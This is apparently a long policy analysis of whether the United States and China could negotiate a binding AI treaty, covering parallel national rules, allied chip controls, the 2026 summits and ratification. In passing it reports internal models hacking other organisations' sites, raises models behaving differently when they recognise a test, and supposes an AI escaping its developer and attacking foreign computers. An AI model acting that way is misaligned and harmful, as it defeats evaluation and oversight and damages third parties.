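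A coalition could begin the monitoring and incident-sharing that Carney described even if neither the United States nor China joined. These are proposals for coordination, though, not for a treaty. Carney also had a difficult audience, since Trump warned in Shenzhen that week that regulation could hamper innovation.

The Digital Cooperation Organization is an intergovernmental body whose members include Pakistan and Cyprus. At its assembly in Kuwait in February 2026, its secretary-general, Deemah AlYahya, said that members were "initiating negotiations toward an AI Treaty" (Cyprus Mail, *Cyprus positioned as EU gateway at DCO general assembly in Kuwait*, 2026). If those talks produce a text, it will directly test whether states without a leading frontier lab can draft rules that matter to the countries that have one.

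The members of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, have already negotiated a binding convention on AI with several outside states, including the United States but not China. They opened it for signature in September 2024. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, describes it as the first binding international treaty on AI, but expects exemptions for most private-sector activities to limit its effect. Private companies build the frontier models, so the convention largely fails to cover them. According to Magliveras, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it by August 2026, and none had ratified it. A regional group can therefore agree on legal language even if the United States and China do not both take part, but this one did so by leaving out the hardest subject, and states were still slow to sign and ratify the text.

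### An allied treaty led by Washington

American allies would have far more leverage if the United States led them. In a 2024 study, Belfield sets out a US-led approach based on access to chips. Governments would first regulate large training runs at home, and an International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor those rules. The agency could grow out of an existing network of government AI safety institutes, whose members included the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and several European countries.

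A "Secure Chips Agreement" would enforce the agency's standards by limiting imports of the most advanced AI chips to countries whose regulation the agency had certified. Members would register each chip under a unique identity, track its owners and carry out random audits. Belfield also proposes that the allies and their companies train frontier models in a joint project. Agreements with adversaries are the project's last phase, so China would face an established system it had not helped to design.

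The leverage comes from how few companies make the necessary equipment. Belfield counts 1 to 3 suppliers at many steps of the AI chip supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive nuclear-related goods that exporting countries control. An allied group could therefore withhold chips more effectively than nuclear exporters can withhold their goods.

This route could bring one superpower under binding rules from the start, which a middle-power coalition cannot promise. But it gives China a strong reason to build its own chip industry instead of joining, and the offer of chips becomes less valuable as that industry improves. It also needs a willing American government. Belfield wrote when Washington was asking developers to report their largest training runs and backing international testing. By February 2026, it was voting almost alone against a scientific panel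 with no regulatory power. Belfield expected the institutions to take years or decades to build.

### If neither giant signs

The main objection to both sequences is that the United States and China can stay out. In 2017, 122 states voted at a UN conference to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. An AI treaty among countries with few frontier developers could end the same way. It might do harm if its members held back their own developers while the leading labs carried on, since that would widen the lead the treaty was supposed to control. Requiring American and Chinese ratification would prevent this, but either country could then keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it.

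Supporters can reply that gaining consent early saves time later. The two governments may become willing only after a serious accident, when nobody will want to spend a year explaining basic terms to a hundred delegations. With the NPT, other states took nearly ten months to amend the identical US and Soviet drafts, and ratification took another twenty. Working with other states in advance could save much of the ten months, but it would shorten ratification only if governments also prepared their parliaments and domestic laws beforehand.

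This advantage disappears if Washington and Beijing join late and insist on rewriting the core, because every other state would then have to agree again. The safest parts to draft early are those that depend least on a bargain between the two: how to define an AI chip, what an incident report must contain, how to pay for inspectors, and what poorer members receive in return. A ceiling on training is riskier to draft early because each of the two will judge it by how it affects its position relative to the other. A number that a hundred other governments had already settled would probably be the first thing they reopened.

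## The case for parallel national rules instead of a treaty

Some people, mostly policy analysts in Washington, want the United States and China to each write their own AI rules and talk regularly about safety instead of negotiating a treaty. They think a binding agreement is not achievable for now, and some of them fear that negotiating one would disrupt exchanges that could make both countries safer.

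### Contact without a bargain

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), makes the most modest version of the case. They want technical experts from the two governments to meet often and compare how they test models and reduce risks. Neither side would give anything up in return for action by the other. They write that the two governments should not aim at a binding treaty "or even shared norms".

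Their short agenda covers AI-enabled cyberattacks, help with making weapons of mass destruction, and failures such as faulty code that could wreck critical infrastructure. They exclude three subjects. Export controls on chips belong in other talks. Beijing would see pressure to restrict China's open-weight models as an attempt to hold back Chinese industry, though the two sides could still compare ways of making such models safer. Chinese access to the most advanced American models is politically impossible in Washington. Red lines and limits on releases might come later, once the talks have restored a minimum of trust.

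MacCarthy and Schonander use as their model a 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials negotiated when and where to announce it, but each government already had its own reasons for the policy. It is an easy case, though, because governments give up little by keeping a person in charge of a nuclear launch, and no company loses a product.

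In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan (2026) calls his version "AI safety in parallel". He argues that each country should reduce AI risks for its own security, whatever the other does. He rules out trading safety measures for looser chip controls because a government that adopts such measures only as a concession will do so half-heartedly. Unlike MacCarthy and Schonander, he would welcome a binding agreement as a bonus, and he admits that parallel action might not be enough.

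A third proposal is based on the state of the two bureaucracies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) forecasts a layered arrangement rather than a single arms-control treaty or a purely technical exchange, and expects it to take at least one to two years to emerge. Expert bodies would compare evaluations, security and diplomatic officials would oversee them, and the two governments would add narrow confidence-building measures, beginning with cybersecurity and biological misuse.

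The main practical obstacle, on this account, is an "expertise-authority gap". In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) knows the most about testing frontier models, but it works through voluntary agreements with the labs and cannot stop a release. The security agencies have more authority but less testing experience. China has no clearly empowered evaluator either. Its nearest equivalent to CAISI is a network of institutes, several of which test models, but the network itself does not. A treaty would face the same problem, because somebody in each government would have to apply it.

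### How rules can move together without a shared text

Each government begins by adopting its own rules. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) sketches possible American rules. A technical body would set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test each model before release and certify those that passed. Companies that distribute models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, would have to check that foreign open models were certified before hosting them. China could build a similar system or rely on the American one. It already reviews models before deployment, mainly to control what they generate.

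This is slightly at odds with the Brookings commentary. American diplomats would not press China about open-weight models, but a Chinese model that failed the American tests would still lose its American hosts. A release certificate also would not cover models that a company uses only internally. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites.

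Next, each side gives the other enough information to be believed. Sheehan does not expect American officials to take a Chinese promise on trust. He thinks that in a long technical conversation they can tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk, which is some evidence of what those counterparts might do. Without any information, each government will assume the other has abandoned safety to win.

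The exchange is also risky, because a method of testing for an ability can help someone build it. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, suggested starting with selected incidents, including ones already public, and leaving detailed disclosure rules for later, according to *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. The official dialogue has so far been close to this approach. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that it would include sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

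Finally, each government adjusts its rules as it learns about the other's. Nothing obliges it to, so it will tighten them only where doing so benefits its own country, whatever the other does. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety test slows a country's AI development, a loss of 3 units, but prevents 5 units of expected harm to it. The country gains 2 units by testing even if its rival does nothing, so it doesn't need a treaty.

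Now suppose that a ceiling on training takes 10 units of benefit from the country that adopts it and spares each country 6 units of harm. A country that adopts the ceiling alone has a net loss of 4. If both adopt it, each loses 10 units of benefit and avoids 12 of harm, for a net gain of 2. But each would gain 6 if only the other adopted it, so both have a reason to cheat. Parallel rules therefore cannot produce the ceiling, although they can produce the test.

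Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many important measures resemble the test. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists mandatory safety testing and monitoring for dangerous capabilities among the rules that could make frontier AI safer without capping it. Research on controlling AI may belong in the same group. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States might gain by publishing its work even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could use it to make their models safer.

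### When one side defects

Under parallel rules, the two governments make no promises to each other, so neither can break one. If Beijing stopped testing its models, the United States would be less safe, but Washington would still have its own reasons to test American models. Washington could also change its rules without giving notice.

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from an American think tank published shortly before the May 2026 summit, gives the risk of defection as the main reason to hold talks without signing an agreement. Its first example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships of five powers. Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building freely, after the others had spent years planning their navies around the limits. Its second example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union joined the convention and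 secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, which the states that complied did not anticipate.

Japan's withdrawal is an argument for a treaty. Japan left openly, so its rivals knew they had to respond, whereas a government could quietly relax a domestic rule without warning anyone. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, failed because it had no inspectors. The R Street Institute thinks an AI treaty would share that weakness, since AI has nothing as easy to count as naval tonnage. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on counting chips and training computation instead, so the objection holds only if inspectors cannot count these reliably.

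Informal arrangements have a poor record too. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that in 2015 the two governments agreed not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage. The pledge was short-lived. It depended on judging intent, and neither side trusted the other to do that. Kimmel also recalls that when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried a telephone link set up for crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

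### What other states would have to do

Under parallel national rules, other governments would not have to sign anything, which avoids the resentment that a text already finished by the US and China might cause. MacCarthy and Schonander would let the bilateral talks grow into a network of specialised officials from many countries. The existing network of AI safety institutes is one precedent. Both writers insist that any such forum stay "rigidly non-regulatory".

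Other countries could still be subject to rules they had no part in writing. MacCarthy's certificate would apply to every foreign open model on an American hosting service, so a French or Indian developer would have to pass American tests. Its government would have no vote on those tests and no treaty to join.

Parallel national rules also place no duties on other states. A developer that faced strict rules in both the United States and China could rent a data centre elsewhere. A treaty can address this by making access to chips depend on membership. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could enforce a halt without worldwide membership. Washington and Beijing could try to withhold chips from third countries without a treaty, but they would have to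 coordinate their export controls, a subject MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep out of the talks.

### After a change of government

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel lapsed after the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society blames this mainly on staffing by generalist diplomats and White House officials, with no technical institution behind them to continue the work. MacCarthy and Schonander say instead that the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political officials, so the discussion drifted into trade. Their account suggests that better-matched delegations might be enough, whereas Asia Society's implies that both governments need to build institutions first.

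Domestic rules can outlast a dialogue if a legislature has passed them. Illinois, for example, will require outside audits of frontier models by law from January 2028. Federal policy is less settled. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary testing framework, but a later president could revoke it. Policy can also shift within one presidency. The White House removed CAISI's new head after four days, and officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations.

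A ratified treaty binds the state, so a new president inherits it and can leave it only by withdrawing openly. That is harder than letting meetings lapse, even where the treaty allows withdrawal, as the NPT does.

Talks can also stop without any change of government. China suspended several dialogues with the United States after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. In November 2026, analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said that new American curbs on AI chips threatened to test the détente. Even if negotiators leave export controls off the agenda, a dispute over them could end the talks.

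### Why treaty advocates expect parallel restraint to fail

People who want a treaty reply that voluntary restraint will be weakest when it matters most. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the related problem of how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and identifies two obstacles. The first, the power shift problem, is that a state may keep a promise while the prize is small but break it once AI offers overwhelming power, because the gain would then outweigh the damage to its reputation. The second, the type shift problem, is that leaders and their aims change, so today's good intentions are weak evidence of what later leaders will intend.

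The same reasoning applies to safety rules. In the earlier example, a country tested its models because testing spared it a harm of 5 at a loss of only 3. If being first became much more valuable and the loss from slowing down rose to 8, testing would leave the country 3 worse off, and it would have a reason to stop. But the expected harm could also rise, and if it reached 10, testing would still be worthwhile. Governments will keep testing voluntarily only while they think the harm it prevents outweighs the advantage they lose by slowing down.

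*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that the desire to win already prevails. Governments profess support for "responsible AI", but talk of a race leads them to defer or dilute concrete limits. "We can't pause," Bessent said, for example, on 8 September 2026. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His remark is evidence about ceilings more than about tests, but it shows a senior official basing American policy on what China does, contrary to Sheehan's approach.

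Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary disclosure could ease such suspicions. If each country chose which chips to open to monitoring, each would assume that the other was hiding some. Weak restraint could even do harm. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for what Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes as essentially an arms control deal between the two countries. The first post warns that an ineffective pause could use up political support and a country's lead while the world's stock of chips kept growing, but still considers a simple slowdown probably better than nothing.

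Signing a treaty would not by itself solve the power shift problem, since a government can withdraw or cheat if it stands to gain enough. So the treaty advocates' reply is an argument for inspections and penalties rather than for a treaty itself. Parallel rules could include some inspections if both governments invited them, but agreed penalties seem hard to include.

### Practice first, text later

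Supporters of parallel action can answer that shared practice may later become the content of a treaty. Governments that have compared tests for years will have common terms and reporting formats, and their officials will know each other. Kimmel considers treaties unlikely in the near term but expects information sharing to lay a foundation for more ambitious arrangements. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the bilateral dialogue to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures, so that closer cooperation is possible if the governments later want it. MacCarthy and Schonander are less interested in this path, since they want any regulatory cooperation to proceed separately.

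Scher and colleagues partly agree with the answer, since their own staged plan begins with confidence-building and transparency, which they say is how arms control has usually developed. Other treaty advocates object to the delay. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, advises against taking smaller steps first, on the ground that the danger may not become much clearer before it is too late.

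Some preparatory work would be useful under either approach. The Center for American Progress does not expect a treaty soon, but it wants the two governments to define a "genuine security threat" that would require them to slow development. The conditional treaty proposed in 2024 would also need such a definition.

Shared practice will probably grow first where the two governments already agree, and that may be a small area. Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six participants in unofficial dialogues to rate twelve possible topics. The former officials rated only two topics above 50 per cent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The dialogue participants were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample was small, and most of the thirteen were Kimmel's own contacts. But if the former officials are right, years of exchanges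 could supply a treaty's articles on testing and incident reports and still leave the ceiling on training to be negotiated from scratch.

Sheehan's case would be stronger if either government kept a burdensome safety rule after the other had dropped its own, or if the dialogue continued through a serious dispute over chips and into the next American administration. The case for a treaty would be stronger if officials began to relax domestic rules and cited the rival's progress as the reason. It would also be stronger if developers could not stop models from behaving differently when they recognise a test, a problem that Sheehan raised in October 2026. Test results would then reassure nobody, and governments would need limits that they could check without relying on a model's behaviour, such as a cap on computation. If inspectors could not check those either, a treaty would have the same weakness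 as the Biological Weapons Convention, and parallel rules might be the most that the two governments could safely accept.

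## Whether the two governments would sign binding terms

The United States and China have signed no binding agreement on AI. Since 2024 they have published one shared sentence about nuclear weapons and two nearly identical announcements of talks. Other commitments appear in only one government's account. They do sign binding agreements on other subjects. In December 2024 they renewed a 1979 agreement on scientific cooperation for five years, but Washington limited it to basic research, excluding AI and other sensitive technologies.

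### Geneva, the United Nations and Lima

The Geneva talks of May 2024 resulted from an agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi the previous November. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the meeting as a way to manage risk, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China saw it more as a pillar of the wider relationship, much as climate talks had once been. In separate summaries of the talks, the United States raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry.

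In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI, both without a vote. The United States led the March resolution, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and China co-sponsored it. China led the July resolution, on helping countries build AI capacity, and the United States co-sponsored it. Each government thus endorsed a text the other had largely written, the closest they have come to co-drafting one. This committed them to little, since the resolutions are recommendations, exclude military AI and set no limit on what developers may build.

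After Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, both governments published a statement affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, calls this the most significant advance in a process with modest results. It also says the leaders agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems, but their statement covered only the decision to use the weapons. A machine could still choose the targets and recommend a launch, as long as a human made that decision. The statement also gave neither side a way to check the other's compliance.

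### Beijing, New York and Washington

Official talks then stopped until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Four days after the visit ended, China's foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington think tank CSIS observed in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that the announcement had no time frame and that the United States had issued nothing similar. The two sides signed nothing, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an interviewer that they had discussed "guardrails" for AI, according to The New Arab's *Trump says made 'fantastic trade deals' with Xi*.

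Trade officials took charge of the AI talks that followed. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, which cites Reuters, this was because the trade teams already had a stable channel and met often. The analysis predicted that the talks would lean towards export controls as a result. This arrangement gives the talks regular meetings, which the Geneva channel lacked, but the same officials discuss AI safety and argue about tariffs.

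On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and said afterwards that the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI, so the ministry was evidently not counting Geneva.

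Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23–25 September, and each government published a list of results. The American wording below is from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording is from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
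|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement listed |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
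| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |
| Limits on models, training or chips | None | None |

The two accounts are similar enough to show that officials had agreed on the wording. The difference over the name would matter in a treaty, which has to define what it covers. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while Scher and colleagues' draft treaty uses "superintelligence" only for systems substantially smarter than humans. Depending on which meaning applied, a "super intelligence treaty" could cover every chatbot or no existing system. Defining the covered systems by a training-compute threshold would avoid this ambiguity.

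The incident channel is the most concrete item, but Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it or what each side would have to tell the other. The Chinese list shows more progress on a related subject. It records that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but neither list includes a commitment to produce a document on AI.

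The two leaders described their positions differently on the day they met. Trump posted that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, adding "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. This is a good reason to be wary of any agreement that only one government reports.

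### What happened in Shenzhen

Bessent raised expectations for the next meeting in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times, he said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, which would cover testing methods and ways to keep human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions, saying the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the APEC summit. Several headlines afterwards announced that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, including BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). These reports rest on Trump's account of the conversation in a single interview with NBC News that day. He said that he and Xi both thought it positive to have guardrails, at least at a minimal level. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, Trump replied that they had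 not gone into definitions, according to *Trump* (2026) in the Danish newspaper B.T., which draws on a Reuters report.

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails. It reports that Xi called on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI security risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control, and that Trump called for more cooperation in farm products, energy and super intelligence. Xinhua's use of "AI" for Xi's remarks and "super intelligence" for Trump's suggests that Beijing had not adopted the American term. The article mentions only one new document that the two sides agreed to prepare, an action plan for "strategic stability" in the relationship as a whole.

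Bessent reported a second agreement the next day. He told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he described the rule as covering only "major military actions", and then as covering the launch of a major operation. A rule for any military decision would require a person to approve each target that an armed drone selects, whereas a rule for launching major operations would allow the drone to select targets without approval once a general had started the campaign.

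Xinhua did not report an agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI, only a general remark by Xi about human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the rule would work. The 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons is narrower, but it is better evidence of agreement because both governments published it.

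It is doubtful that the November round of the dialogue took place. Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor Bessent's interview mentions a separate meeting of AI officials, and neither government has published results from one. The Korea Times had interpreted the September deadline as referring to the leaders' meeting. If their conversation counted as the exchange, the governments technically kept their promise. But a conversation about AI during part of a presidential meeting is much less than the comparison of testing methods Bessent had described.

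### What a binding text would add

The incident channel would be the easiest of these items to turn into a treaty obligation, and it has a precedent. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. It required each to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. It bound both governments as soon as they signed it.

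An AI version would need a trigger, a deadline and a list of what the notice must contain. For example, each government might have to tell the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system had escaped its developer's control and attacked computers abroad. Officials drafting that requirement would have to settle questions that the phrase "a bilateral communication channel" leaves open, such as whether an attack counts if a criminal ordered it and whether a government must report an incident at a secret military laboratory. Disclosure would also be harder than in 1971, because a report of how a model escaped could reveal how capable it was.

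When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed the UN Security Council in September, he proposed, according to Roytburg, starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The United States and China are already parties to the convention that bans those weapons, so they would give up little by agreeing. But the new ban would add little to the convention unless it required them to make developers test for the danger.

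The two governments are much further from agreeing to a ceiling on training. None of the 2026 announcements contains a number, a prohibition or any reference to inspection. They commit the governments to "exchange views", and either government could keep that commitment for years without changing how it regulates any model.

The declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen on 19 November gives some idea of what great powers now produce when they draft a text together, even on nuclear weapons, which treaties have covered for sixty years. They reaffirmed Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but set no timetable. They also backed UN reform, larger fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials in international courts.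 Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The three governments could evidently agree on a common text quickly, which is the first requirement for a co-drafted AI treaty. They did so by leaving out everything that would have required a concession from any of them. The declaration does not mention three-way talks on nuclear reductions, which Trump has wanted since his first term. China has always refused such talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries. European allies still disliked the summit, so the three powers suffered some of the political damage of a great-power deal without securing the obligations that would come with one.

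Trump's stated policy also counts against a binding text. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written after the September summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A purely bilateral notification agreement would be compatible with both statements, but the great-power-first sequence would not, because it ends in rules for everyone. Under present policy, the United States might therefore accept a bilateral agreement but refuse the global rules meant to follow it.

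### Chips

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is still the H200, a second-tier product. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to build their own supply, though he thought they were many years behind. Looser chip controls had been among Xi's main requests in September.

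The dispute is an obstacle to a treaty because it is about what a treaty would limit. Suppose the largest training run an American developer can manage uses 10 units of computation and the largest Chinese one uses 4. A freeze at those levels would make the American lead permanent, while a common ceiling of 3 would erase it. China would probably reject the freeze for the same reason it rejects three-way nuclear talks. The ceiling would require the United States to give up more than China, and Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Export controls let Washington hold China back without its consent, so a treaty has to offer something the controls do not, such as inspections of Chinese data centres or protection from a danger that both sides create.

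The controls could still help bring about a deal, since the United States could offer to relax them in return for binding limits and inspections. But China would keep chips delivered in the first year if it left the treaty in the third. The shortage of H200 orders may also be an early sign that the offer is losing value. Washington would probably get the most in exchange for relaxing the controls while China still needs the chips, which is also when American officials are most reluctant to sell them.

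### Getting a text through Washington and Beijing

A treaty in the US constitutional sense needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present before the president can ratify it. If all 100 vote, 34 can block ratification. The Senate approved New START, a nuclear treaty with Russia, by 71 votes to 26 in 2010. It rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against.

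The president can also conclude an executive agreement, which does not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Some executive agreements rest on the president's own constitutional powers. Others rest on a law that both houses pass by ordinary majorities, although opponents in the Senate can usually force supporters to find 60 votes to end debate. Treaties and both kinds of executive agreement are equally binding under international law. American law is stricter about arms control. A 1961 statute forbids the government from agreeing to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way, except by treaty or with authorisation from Congress. Whether a cap on training AI models limits "armaments" is an open question, but it would be hard to argue that a cap covering the Pentagon's models does not. A president could therefore probably sign an incident-notification agreement alone,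 but would need Congress for a cap on training.

An agreement made without Congress is also easier to abandon. President Obama brought the United States into the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote. Trump withdrew, Biden rejoined, and Trump withdrew again. Chinese negotiators therefore have reason to ask for a Senate vote, or to offer less without one.

China's government negotiates treaties, and the Standing Committee of its legislature, the National People's Congress, decides whether to ratify the important ones. The committee has about 170 members, meets roughly every two months and needs only a simple majority. It does not defy the Communist Party's leaders, so a text that Xi wanted would pass quickly. China approved WAICO's founding agreement within about four months. When the leaders have doubts about a treaty, it usually never comes to a vote.

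The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, but thirty years later neither has ratified it. The US Senate rejected it, and many analysts think Beijing is waiting for Washington to ratify first. The treaty cannot enter into force unless both do, and an AI treaty with the same condition could stall in the same way. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing to apply their text provisionally while their legislatures considered it. The Vienna Convention allows this, but the American government could apply the text only within the president's existing powers.

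The November 2026 elections make the American side harder to predict. Republicans lost control of Congress, so from January 2027 Democrats will set the Senate's timetable and decide when a treaty gets a hearing. Neither party alone has the two-thirds of the Senate needed to approve a treaty, so one that Trump negotiated with Xi would need many Democratic votes. Democrats accuse Trump of bowing to adversaries, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, called the three-way summit in Shenzhen "a historic embarrassment". But Democrats are generally more willing than the White House to regulate AI, and Trump could bring along Republican senators who would oppose the same text from a Democratic president.

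Time is also short. The NPT took about two and a half years to get from the first private talks to the Senate's consent. At that pace, a treaty process that began in September 2026 would reach Senate consent in March 2029, two months after Trump leaves office, and the talks that began that September were not treaty talks.

### Whether talks like these lead to a treaty

Observers disagree about the value of the 2026 summits. Stan (2026) dismisses the May talks in the title of *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Two days before the September summit, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that he thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that the two governments might cooperate on the most dangerous risks. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough in September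 either, but valued the working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

Chinese scholars are more hopeful. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) called the decision to resume talks significant and argued for practical cooperation alongside competition. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) judged the long-term prospects promising. Both views are largely compatible with the American scepticism, because a working group can help in a crisis without ever producing a treaty.

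The history of the NPT suggests that a concession from either government would be better evidence of willingness to sign than continued meetings. US–Soviet talks on the treaty moved forward after Washington gave up its plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Neither government has made a comparable concession on AI. The United States tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen summit, and China has not publicly offered to let anyone inspect its data centres.

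The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026. The known agenda is the tariff cuts that the two sides have been preparing and the future of a tariff truce that expires in January. Neither government has announced an AI text for the meeting, and the United States, as host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI. A short agreement that defined an AI incident and required each side to report incidents would be realistic during Trump's term. A binding ceiling on training would require one of the governments to give up a position it was still defending in November.

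## How much of frontier AI the two states control

Five states had tested nuclear weapons by the end of 1964: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. The first two wrote the core of the NPT, which took effect while France and China were still outside it. Far more than five states build AI models, which is one objection to repeating this approach for AI. But the objection applies much less to the largest models, because the number of builders falls quickly as training runs get bigger.

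### Counting the builders

Training a model with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019*. Almost any government and many universities could pay for that. Epoch AI's database *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) listed five such models by 2020 and 127 by 2024, plus 94 more that had probably passed the mark. An agreement between Washington and Beijing alone could not control work this cheap.

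Most models on lists of notable AI models come from the United States and China, even though these lists can include small models. For 2024, The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper, reported 40 from the United States, 15 from China and three from France, the same figures as Stanford University's AI Index. For 2025, the bank MUFG (2026) used Epoch's data to count 104 notable language models from the United States, 62 from China, nine from South Korea, six from Europe and two from the United Kingdom. The United States and China together account for 91 per cent of the 2025 list.

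Epoch AI also searched for models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the level that the EU's AI Act uses to identify models with "systemic risks". By mid-2025 it had found 33. Sorting them by developer and estimated size gives this count:

| Computation used in training | Models | Developers | Home states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or more | 33 | 12 | United States (7 developers), China (3), France (1), Saudi Arabia (1) |
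| 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> or more | 12 | 6 | United States (5), China (1) |
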